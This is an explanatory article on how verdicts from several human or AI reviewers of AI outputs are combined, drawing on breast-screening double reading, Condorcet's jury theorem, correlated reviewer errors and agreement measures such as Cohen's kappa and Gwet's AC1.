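# Combining several reviewers of AI outputs: double reading, agreement, arbitration and cost

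## How several reviewers are turned into one decision

Companies that build or use AI systems pay people to check the systems' outputs, and increasingly they also use other AI systems to do this. A reviewer looks at an output, such as an answer to a medical question or a piece of code, and either passes it or flags it as a problem. Reviewers pass some bad outputs and flag some good ones, and the usual remedy is to add more reviewers. When reviewers disagree, someone has to choose a rule for combining their verdicts, and different rules can turn the same verdicts into different decisions.

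The problem comes up when an AI system is trained, tested and used. During training, several people often label the same example, judging whether a reply is insulting or which of two answers is better, and the developer needs one label to train on. During testing, graders mark a model's answers, and the model's score depends on whose mark counts. Before an output reaches a user, a moderator or an automatic filter may check it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists output controls and content filters among the safeguards that can keep an image generator from producing sexual images of people without their consent.

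Much of the evidence on combining reviewers comes from breast screening rather than AI. In many countries, two specialists, called readers, judge every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). This is known as double reading.

### One reviewer and 10,000 outputs

In a hypothetical queue of 10,000 AI outputs, 100 are harmful. One reviewer checks them all, catches 80 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

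| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags, which in this queue is 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of sound items that the reviewer leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged items that are real problems, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are real problems, here 1%.

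The positive predictive value is only 14% because sound outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a reviewer who is right about 95% of the sound outputs still raises about six false flags for every real one. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, the same reviewer, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would make 800 catches and 450 false flags, a positive predictive value of 64%. This assumes that the reviewer judges in the same way when problems are common, which a person may not. A positive predictive value from a test set with many harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to live traffic.

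Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The example reviewer gives the right verdict on 94.85% of the queue, but a reviewer who never flags anything would be right on 99%.

The example is invented, but its numbers are not far from those of a human specialist. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies with about 252,000 participants and reported 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a single reader. Its worked figures assume a prevalence of 0.7%. All three studies used film mammograms, which digital images have since largely replaced.

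"Recall" means different things in machine learning and breast screening. In machine learning it is another name for sensitivity, so the example reviewer has a recall of 80%. In breast screening, to recall a woman is to call her back for further tests, and the *recall rate* is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back. The example reviewer's recall rate would be 5.75% (575 of 10,000). High recall is desirable in machine learning, whereas a high recall rate is often criticised in screening. *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance* uses the screening sense, though a machine-learning engineer could easily mistake the diagram in its title for a plot of precision (the machine-learning term for positive predictive value) against sensitivity. Among the reading units in that study, the median recall rate for women at their first screen in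 2010 was 4.9%, with a median positive predictive value of 13.3%. English screening staff also use "routine recall" to mean nearly the opposite of calling a woman back for tests. A woman who goes back to routine recall has a clear result and waits for her next invitation. "Sensitivity" is the safer term because it means the same thing in both fields.

### Rules for combining verdicts

When two reviewers judge an item, it may be flagged by both, one or neither. A combination rule determines what happens in each case.

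| Rule | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-flags | Flagged | Flagged | Passed |
| Both-must-flag | Flagged | Passed | Passed |
| Majority of three | Flagged | Third reviewer's vote decides | Passed |
| Consensus | Flagged | The two discuss it and decide | Passed |
| Arbitration of discordant cases | Flagged | Arbitrator decides | Passed |
| Arbitration of every flagged case | Arbitrator decides | Arbitrator decides | Passed |

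Under the *either-flags rule*, an output is flagged if at least one reviewer flags it. A harmful output gets through only if both reviewers miss it, so the pair catches at least as many problems as the better reviewer would alone. But the pair also raises every false flag that either reviewer raises. The European Commission guideline notes that calling women back on either reader's flag necessarily lowers specificity, and it presents consensus and arbitration as ways to limit the drop.

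The *both-must-flag rule* has the opposite trade-off. It produces fewer false flags, because both reviewers have to make the same mistake, but it misses more real problems, because a miss by either reviewer is enough.

Neither rule requires both reviewers to read the whole queue. Under either-flags, the second reviewer needs to see only the outputs the first one passed, 9,425 in the example. Under both-must-flag, the second reviewer needs to see only the 575 that the first one flagged. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* describes both versions for mammograms. A second radiologist who checks only the normal screens will probably raise the share of women called back, and one who checks only the abnormal screens will probably lower it. However, a second reviewer who receives only flagged items knows the first verdict before looking, which makes *blinding* (hiding each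 reviewer's verdict from the other until both have decided) impossible.

A *majority vote* needs an odd number of reviewers or a rule for ties. With three reviewers, two flags are enough for a majority. Larger panels can choose any threshold, so a panel of five could act on one flag, on three, or only on all five. If the first two of three reviewers agree, the third vote cannot change the result, so the third reviewer can judge only the *discordant cases*, the ones on which the first two differ.

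In *consensus*, the two reviewers discuss each case they disagree on. The rule must also cover cases where they still disagree afterwards. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm and colleagues, 2009) studied a Dutch arrangement in which a woman went for further tests if at least one radiologist still thought it necessary after the meeting, so an unresolved disagreement counted as a flag. Norway also sends cases to consensus when both reviewers have flagged them. Its radiologists score each mammogram on a five-point scale for the probability of cancer, and *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) describes how a score of 2 or more from either radiologist, or from both, sent the case to a consensus meeting. A scale like that also requires a decision about which scores count as a flag, before the reviews are combined.

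In *arbitration*, a further reviewer or a small panel sees the item and the earlier verdicts, then makes the decision. The third voter in a majority judges the item without seeing those verdicts, whereas an arbitrator knows who flagged it and perhaps why, which is useful but may bias the decision. If only disagreements go to arbitration, items that both reviewers flagged stay flagged, and the total number of flagged items is between the totals under the both-must-flag and either-flags rules. If every flagged item goes to arbitration, the arbitrator can overrule two reviewers who agree, so the total can be lower than under both-must-flag.

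The last column of the table is the same in every row because nobody goes back to an item that both reviewers passed. A meeting or an arbitrator therefore can't catch a problem that both reviewers missed. For any given pair, the either-flags rule gives the highest possible sensitivity. Later steps can only remove flags, in the hope that most of those removed are false.

### A two-person rule in European law

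At least one law already prescribes a combination rule. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers remote biometric identification systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the act, defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data (such as a face image) with a reference database. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must ensure that the organisation using such a system takes no action on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

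This is the both-must-flag rule, with "flag" meaning "confirm the match". If either person doesn't confirm the match, the process stops. That makes sense if the main worry is acting against the wrong person, but it means some correct matches will go unused. The paragraph provides no arbitrator for a split verdict. It also doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer, although "separately" suggests independent checks.

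The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is broad because many of these systems are likely to be used in those fields, so how widely the requirement applies depends largely on national law.

The duty does not apply yet either. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027, citing delays with technical standards and national authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Systems already on the market before the new date come under the duty only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

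### The path of a double-read mammogram

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for breast screening every three years from age 50 until their 71st birthday. A mammographer takes two images of each breast, and *Breast screening pathway requirements* calls for double reading of every examination. The first reader decides whether the woman should come back for tests, and the second reader then judges the same images, often without being blinded to the first decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British software lets the second reader look up that decision, and four of the five UK services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* did not use blinding.

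If both readers pass the images, the woman should get her result within two weeks and goes back to screening every three years. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. If both flag it, the next step depends on her local service. Three of those five services arbitrated only disagreements, while the other two arbitrated every flagged case. Women who are called back go to an assessment clinic, where staff examine them, take more images and, if necessary, take a needle sample.

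The form of arbitration seems to affect how readers behave. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared two London centres. Before arbitration, when a flag from either reader counted as positive, specificity was 93.6% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 88.8% at the centre that arbitrated every flag. After arbitration, it was 96.4% and 96.6% respectively. The study attributes the gap before arbitration to the centres' different practices. Presumably readers flag more freely when they know that someone will review every flag. Arbitrating every flag also meant more work for the arbitrators, who saw 11.3% of cases at that centre and 3.9% at the other. A reviewer's sensitivity and specificity should probably be measured again when the arbitration rule changes.

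Screening is so informative because it usually becomes clear later whether a woman had cancer. A woman who comes back for tests gets a diagnosis. If both readers passed her, a cancer may still be found through symptoms before her next invitation (an *interval cancer*) or at her next screen. NHS services collect data on interval cancers partly to learn how earlier decisions turned out, and *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* mentions estimating the whole programme's sensitivity as one use of the data. Screening also produces large datasets. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) had two independent decisions for each of 401,682 women at 22 English centres.

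Even so, the number of misses depends partly on how a miss is defined. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted 352 cancers found at the original screen, 136 interval cancers and 235 found at the next round. The original screening caught 72% of cancers (352 of 488) if only the interval cancers count as misses, but 49% if the next-round cancers count too. Many of the later cancers were probably impossible for any reader to detect at the time. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in which specialists who knew of the cancer could see it on the earlier mammogram in only 20 to 25% of interval cases.

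Cancer screening and the review of AI outputs both involve a long queue, few real problems, and a decision to flag or pass each case. But a missed tumour grows until somebody finds it, whereas a harmful answer that two reviewers have passed may never be discovered unless a user complains or the developer pays to have passed outputs checked again. People can also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, even with unlimited time to study it, and no test can settle the question as a biopsy can for a tumour.

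## What probability theory predicts when reviewers are added

Suppose a second reviewer joins the first on the queue of 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. Both have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the second reviewer misses 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones regardless of what the first reviewer decided. Real reviewers rarely meet that assumption, but it makes the arithmetic easy and provides a baseline for judging real panels.

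### Two or three independent reviewers

Under the either-flags rule, the chance that both reviewers miss a harmful output is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the pair catches 96 of the 100. Both reviewers pass a sound output 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the time. The other 9.75% of the 9,900 sound outputs, about 965, get a false flag.

When both reviewers must flag an output, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the sound ones, or about 25 outputs.

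The two reviewers disagree on 32 harmful outputs and about 941 sound ones. If these 973 disagreements go to a third independent reviewer of the same skill, that reviewer catches 80% of the 32 harmful outputs, or 25.6 on average, which brings the total caught to 89.6. The third reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the 941 sound outputs, about 47, which brings the total of false flags to about 72.

| Rule | Harmful outputs caught | False flags | Positive predictive value |
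|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either-flags | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Both-must-flag | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Third reviewer decides discordant cases | 89.6 | 72 | 56% |

Adding a third reviewer catches more errors and raises fewer false flags than using a single reviewer, which the two-reviewer rules cannot both do, and the third reviewer has to look at fewer than a tenth of the outputs. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives the same pattern for medical tests, with formulas that also allow for tests of unequal quality.

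The last row of the table is also the result for a majority vote of three, but only because the third reviewer is independent and exactly as good as the other two. An arbitrator who got every discordant case right would bring the totals to 96 catches and 25 false flags. An arbitrator who tossed a coin would produce 80 catches and 495 false flags, the same as one reviewer working alone, because this amounts to picking one of the two reviewers at random for each case. A real arbitrator could fall anywhere between these, or do worse than the coin. Arbitrators are often more experienced than the first two reviewers, but they see the earlier verdicts and get only the cases on which two competent people disagreed. Their sensitivity and specificity on an ordinary queue are therefore a poor guide to how well they will judge discordant cases.

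### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic result on larger panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. If each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half, then a majority of an odd number *n* of voters is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters out of *n*. This probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions: voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, there are exactly two options, and everyone picks one of them. A reviewer who may answer "unsure" already breaks the last condition.

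*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) includes a proof that shows why extra voters help. Two voters added to an odd-sized panel can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both new voters oppose it. They correct wrong decisions more often than they overturn right ones, by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 4 when *p* is 0.8. In the example, going from one reviewer to three corrects the decision on 12.8 of the 100 harmful outputs and overturns a correct decision on 3.2, a net gain of 9.6. With five reviewers the majority catches 94.2%, and with nine it catches 98.0%.

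If *p* is below one half, the theorem implies that adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate. When each reviewer is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three reviewers and 27% with nine.

This matters even when reviewers are usually right, because *p* has to be above one half for harmful and sound outputs separately. A majority vote is therefore the wrong rule for problems that most reviewers overlook. For example, a reviewer who catches only 40% of harmful outputs and passes 99% of sound ones has an overall accuracy of 98.4% on this queue, but a majority of three such reviewers would catch fewer harmful outputs than one of them alone. Under the either-flags rule, the three would catch 78%.

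Majority voting also gives equal weight to the two kinds of error and, in effect, assumes that the two kinds of output are equally common. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that it makes the fewest errors when both answers are equally likely beforehand. In the example queue, only 1% of outputs are harmful. If three reviewers read everything, about 38 harmful outputs and 71 sound ones would get exactly two flags, so most outputs with two flags would be false alarms. Requiring all three flags would cut the total number of errors from 82 to 50, but it would miss 49 harmful outputs instead of about 10. Few developers would want that trade, which is a reason to set the threshold by how much harm each kind of error does rather than by the total number of errors.

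Reviewers also differ in skill. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extended the theorem to voters of unequal competence. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) explain in *More, better or different?* that the probability of a correct majority still approaches 1 as the group grows, if average competence stays at a fixed level above one half. They add that, for a given average above one half, a panel of equally competent members does worst. Unequal panels do better because some of their members must be above the average, but adding weak reviewers can still lower sensitivity. If two reviewers with 60% sensitivity join one with 95%, they outvote the stronger reviewer often enough that the majority's sensitivity is only 82%.

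If one reviewer is clearly better, a rule that gives everyone the same vote wastes information. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 ways of turning three test results into one decision, using published figures for three COVID-19 antigen tests. One of the efficient rules was to call a person infected if the test with the fewest false positives was positive, or if both of the others were. If the tests err independently, that rule has a sensitivity of about 85%, against 79% for a majority vote, with the same very low false-positive rate. The comparison assumes that the test with the fewest false positives has a specificity of 100%, which is the median estimate and probably slightly too high.

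### When reviewers miss the same outputs

The weakest assumption is independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Reviewers read the same text, often follow the same guidelines, and tend to find the same things difficult.

To see what this does to two reviewers, let *q* be the share of harmful outputs that each one misses. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's score then has an average of *q* and a variance of q(1 − q). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both reviewers miss, minus the q² that independence would give. The *error correlation*, *r*, is that covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

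chance that both miss = q² + r · q(1 − q).

With *q* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.4, the probability that both reviewers miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.104, so the sensitivity of either-flags falls from 96% to 89.6%. Three independent reviewers reach the same figure by majority vote, but this is a coincidence. At a correlation of 1, both reviewers miss exactly the same flaws, and sensitivity returns to 80%.

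The first reviewer misses 20 harmful outputs. An independent second reviewer would catch 16 of these, but at a correlation of 0.4 the second catches only 9.6, or 48%. A second reviewer's sensitivity on the whole queue therefore overstates how many of the first reviewer's misses they will catch. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. When two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first.

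False flags can be correlated too, though not necessarily to the same degree. If *r* is also 0.4 for sound outputs, either-flags produces 777 false flags instead of 965, but both-must-flag produces 213 instead of 25. Both-must-flag also catches 70 harmful outputs instead of 64, but its positive predictive value drops from 72% to 25%.

In real medical data, combined tests can perform differently from what independence predicts. *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests* (Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues, 1994) compared pairs of thyroid hormone tests in 112 people with an underactive thyroid and 441 with a normal one. For one pair, at least one test detected 82.6% of the underactive cases, where independence predicted 92.4%. Both tests were positive in 61.7% of those cases, where independence predicted 51.6%. The study reports a correlation of 0.81 between the hormone levels for this pair,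 but the correlation between the yes-or-no results works out at about 0.5. With 81 healthy people for every patient, requiring both tests to be positive gave a positive predictive value of 35%, where independence predicted 73.5%. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 23% to 62%, but it still excluded the prediction.

Repeating the same test can add even less. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers. If the two tests' errors were independent, counting either positive result would give a sensitivity of 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, while more people without cancer got a positive result. Ten cancers are far too few for a precise estimate, but the example suggests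 that running one AI reviewer twice may not catch as many errors as using two independent reviewers.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a related case with three AI classifiers that identify speakers at city council meetings, all built on one AI model but given different inputs. They were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper describes this as consistent with Condorcet's theorem under weak positive correlation, but the correlation looks stronger than weak. Independent classifiers with those accuracies would have reached about 94%, more than seven percentage points above the best classifier, while the actual vote gained only one point.

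Correlated reviewers also disagree less, which can look like a sign of quality. In the example queue, a correlation of 0.4 cuts the number of discordant cases from 973 to about 584. By the formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026), nine independent reviewers with 80% sensitivity would have at least two members on each side for 56% of harmful outputs, even though the majority would be right 98% of the time. In the paper's simulations, correlation made splits rarer and unanimous mistakes more common. The votes alone therefore don't show whether a panel that nearly always agrees is very accurate or its members are making the same mistakes.

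### The effective number of reviewers

A common way to express the loss is to ask how many independent reviewers would be worth as much as the actual panel. Suppose *k* reviewers each give an output a score, the errors in their scores have the same variance, and every pair has error correlation *r*. The variance of the average score is then the variance of one reviewer's score multiplied by (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For *n* independent reviewers, the multiplier would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of reviewers*:

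k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) derive this in *ROPOLL* for panels of language models that score AI answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applies the formula, which comes from survey statistics, to right-or-wrong verdicts. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/r without exceeding it.

| Reviewers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
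| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Ceiling | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.4, expanding a panel from five reviewers to nine adds the equivalent of 0.2 of an independent reviewer. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would help far more, because three reviewers would then be worth more than nine are at 0.4. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

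The formula assumes equal correlations between all pairs of reviewers, although using an average correlation often works well enough. It also covers only the scatter of the errors, so if every reviewer scores answers one point too high, the average will also be one point too high, however large the effective number of reviewers is.

More importantly, the effective number of reviewers describes the variance of an average, and a majority vote isn't an average. The figure of 2.1 for nine reviewers at *r* = 0.4 therefore doesn't show that their majority will be about as accurate as two independent voters. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that the same pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracies, because they don't determine how often three, five or nine reviewers go wrong together.

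What the effective number does give is a floor. Ladha proved a theorem on correlated votes in 1992, which Arrhenius and Markström restate. For equally skilled reviewers with equal correlations, it implies that the majority is right with a probability of at least

(p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m),

where *m* is the effective number. For nine reviewers with *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.4, the floor is 55%. This is a weak guarantee, given that each reviewer alone is right 80% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström point out that the true figure can be far higher, and give an extreme case in which the majority is always right while the floor sinks towards zero.

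### Hard items and shared habits

Two invented panels show how much panels can differ even when their effective number of reviewers is about the same. In both, each reviewer misses 20 of the 100 harmful outputs on average, and the correlation between reviewers' errors is about 0.4.

On the first panel, the reviewers' errors are correlated only because the same outputs are hard for all of them. Eighty of the harmful outputs are easy, and each reviewer misses 7.5% of them. The other 20 are hard, and each reviewer misses 70% of those. The reviewers never influence one another and may have nothing in common.

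The reviewers on the second panel learned the job from the same training material. For 40% of the harmful outputs, that training determines their verdict, so they all give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. They judge the rest independently.

| Reviewers | Majority sensitivity if independent | With 20 hard items | With a shared habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 83.0% | 85.8% |
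| 9 | 98.0% | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% | 92% |

Nine reviewers have an effective number of about 2.1 on either panel, yet the shares of outputs their majorities catch differ by almost nine percentage points. With hard items, nine reviewers do slightly worse than three. The majority of a very large panel catches an output if a typical reviewer is more likely than not to catch it, and misses it otherwise, so adding reviewers can't recover the 20 hard outputs. If 30 outputs were hard, with a miss rate of 60%, and reviewers missed only about 3% of the rest, the majority of a very large panel would catch 70%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, under premises they consider defensible, large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Large groups can lose that advantage when some outputs fool most reviewers.

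The either-flags rule catches more of the hard outputs. Nine reviewers would all miss a hard output only 4% of the time, so on average fewer than one of the 20 would get through. But if their false flags were independent, they would also flag about 3,660 sound outputs, more than a third of the queue.

The size of the gap in the table depends on how the errors are spread, and either cause, a shared habit or hard outputs, could produce either pattern. For example, a habit that made reviewers likely but not certain to miss 20 particular outputs would produce the figures in the column for hard items. One panel's verdicts are therefore not enough to determine why its members make the same mistakes. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Someone with different training may easily catch errors that come from a shared habit, so replacing one reviewer could help more than adding five, but a different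 reviewer will also miss outputs that are hard for everyone.

Outputs that are hard to review are often hard because the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors who all rely on one body of evidence are not independent in Condorcet's sense, because that evidence is a common cause of their votes. Reviewers of AI outputs are usually in this position. If an answer cites a plausible but nonexistent court case, ten people who only read the answer may all pass it, while one person who looks up the case will not.

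Difficulty has to vary a lot to produce an error correlation as high as 0.4. If reviewers missed 15% of the easy outputs and 40% of the hard ones, with 80 easy and 20 hard as before, the correlation would be only 0.06. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) examined medical tests whose accuracy depends on a hidden factor and found that ignoring the resulting dependence generally caused little bias, even when the factor had a moderate effect. A high correlation therefore suggests that some outputs are far harder than others or that the reviewers have something else in common.

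Working out whether judges make the same errors because the items are hard or because the models share something requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the panel itself. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people who had labelled every item in the main test of language-model judges. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved when items were sorted into three levels, and 13.5% with ten levels. That suggests a cause the models share, but items that are hard for people may not be hard for a language model, so difficulty could account for more of the gap than this method can detect.

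## What kappa and other agreement figures do and do not show

Measuring error correlation requires knowing the right answers. Teams that review AI outputs often have only the reviewers' verdicts, so they report how often the reviewers agree. The simplest figure is *observed agreement*, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high even when reviewers aren't paying attention. If two reviewers each flag a random 5% of a queue, they will agree on about 90.5% of it, almost always because both passed the item.

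*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is an attempt to discount agreement of that kind:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Chance agreement* is the share of items on which the reviewers would agree if each kept their own flag rate but flagged items independently of the other. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if their agreement equals chance agreement, and negative if it is lower.

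### Kappa by hand

The English screening data that Quinn and colleagues analysed make a good worked example. The 192 readers judged the mammograms between 2012 and 2014, and the study left out any woman whose second reader reported having seen the first decision. For the 86,287 women at their first screen, the decisions were:

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
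| First reader recalls | 5,179 | 3,076 | 8,255 |
| First reader does not | 2,466 | 75,566 | 78,032 |
| Total | 7,645 | 78,642 | 86,287 |

The readers agreed on 5,179 + 75,566 = 80,745 women, an observed agreement of 93.6%.

The first reader recalled 9.57% of the women and the second 8.86%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would recall 0.0957 × 0.0886 = 0.85% of the women, and both would pass 0.9043 × 0.9114 = 82.42%. Chance agreement is the sum, 83.27%. Observed agreement was 93.58%, so kappa is (0.9358 − 0.8327) / (1 − 0.8327), or 0.62.

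The readers would agree on about 71,850 women by chance, which leaves 14,437 possible further agreements. They achieved 8,895 of those, or 62%.

Of the 10,721 women whom at least one reader recalled, both readers recalled 5,179 (48%). This overlap is not obvious from the 93.6% agreement or the kappa of 0.62.

### Rare flags and unequal flag rates

Kappa depends on how common flags are as well as on how good the reviewers are. The two independent reviewers from the previous section, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would produce these figures on queues with different shares of harmful outputs:

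| Harmful outputs | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Chance that the other reviewer confirms a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.3% | 89.2% | 0.10 | 15% |
| 10% | 88.3% | 78.1% | 0.46 | 53% |
| 50% | 79.3% | 51.1% | 0.58 | 76% |

The reviewers' skill is the same in every row, but as harmful outputs become rarer, observed agreement rises and kappa falls sharply. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, or the prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of items that reviewers flag.

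The last column suggests that the kappa of 0.10 is not an artefact. On the 1% queue, 495 of each reviewer's 575 flags are false, and the two reviewers' false flags mostly fall on different outputs. The low kappa therefore fairly reflects how rarely they flag the same output.

A smaller effect arises when reviewers flag at different rates. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes two cases in which both reviewers say yes to 40 of 100 items and both say no to 20. In the first case, each reviewer alone says yes to 20 of the remaining items, and kappa is 0.17. In the second, one reviewer alone says yes to 35 and the other to 5, and kappa is 0.24 because the difference in rates lowers chance agreement from 52% to 47.5%. Kappa can therefore rise when one reviewer is much stricter than the other, which is called the bias effect. It hardly matters in the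 English totals, where the first and second readers had similar recall rates. But many people served as first reader, and individual pairs may have differed far more.

### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Two popular alternatives to kappa are less affected when flags are rare. One is the *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1. This is what kappa would be if chance agreement were always 50%. PABAK is easy to compare between studies, but it adds no information to the observed agreement.

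The statistician Kilem Gwet's *AC1* keeps Cohen's formula but replaces chance agreement with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two flag rates. Gwet reasoned that reviewers are sure about some items and guess at random on others, so agreement by luck can occur only on the guessed items. Nobody can observe which items those are, so Gwet estimated their share as 4π(1 − π), reasoning that a nearly even split between flags and passes may be a sign of guessing. Gwet then halved that share because random guesses agree half the time. At the first screens π is 9.2%, so Gwet's chance agreement is about 17%, compared with Cohen's 83%. AC1 is then (0.936 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167), or 0.92.

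The table below shows all four measures for the English data. It also shows *agreement on recalls*, the chance that a second reader also recalls a woman whom one reader has recalled. That last column is calculated from the study's counts and doesn't appear in the study itself.

| Women | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first screens | 93.6% | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 65% |
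| All later screens | 97.2% | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 63% |
| First screens, cancer | 89.8% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 91% |
| First screens, no cancer | 93.6% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 62% |

Quinn and colleagues expected readers to agree more on later screens, when they can compare a mammogram with earlier ones. Observed agreement, PABAK and AC1 rose on later screens, but kappa did not. Kappa was higher for women with cancer than for women without it, whereas the other three measures were lower. Those three also fell when at least one reader had a high recall rate, while kappa showed no clear pattern. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is inappropriate where few people are recalled, and recommend the other three measures.

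The last column complicates that conclusion, because it follows the same pattern as kappa. A recall was no more likely to get a second reader's support on later screens than on first screens. Observed agreement rose on later screens because readers recalled fewer women and so had fewer recalls to disagree about. Readers also agreed much more often about whom to recall among women with cancer than among women without it. Kappa isn't clearly wrong in either comparison. It comes closer to measuring whether readers pick the same women than whether they say the same thing about a typical woman.

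*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) makes a similar distinction. It calls observed agreement an absolute measure and kappa a relative one, because kappa compares disagreement with the variety in the sample. The same half-kilogram error leaves a scale good enough for weighing adults but useless for newborn babies. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis needs the absolute measure. But the paper gives screening, where the task is to pick out abnormal cases from a large population, as an example of a question for relative measures. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to drop kappa in screening.

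The main objection to AC1 is that it is high whenever flags are rare, even if the reviewers' decisions are unrelated. Two readers who recalled women at random, at the same rates as the English readers, would get an AC1 of 0.80 on first screens and 0.92 on later ones. Their PABAK would be 0.67 and 0.86. The English readers' AC1 of 0.97 on later screens is only 0.05 higher than random recall would give.

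Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this to AC1's chance-agreement term, 2π(1 − π), which is the probability that two reviewers disagree if they decide independently and both flag items at rate π. AC1 therefore subtracts expected disagreement from observed agreement, so for any given level of agreement it rises as flags become rarer. In their most extreme example, each reviewer says yes to 90% of items and the two agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

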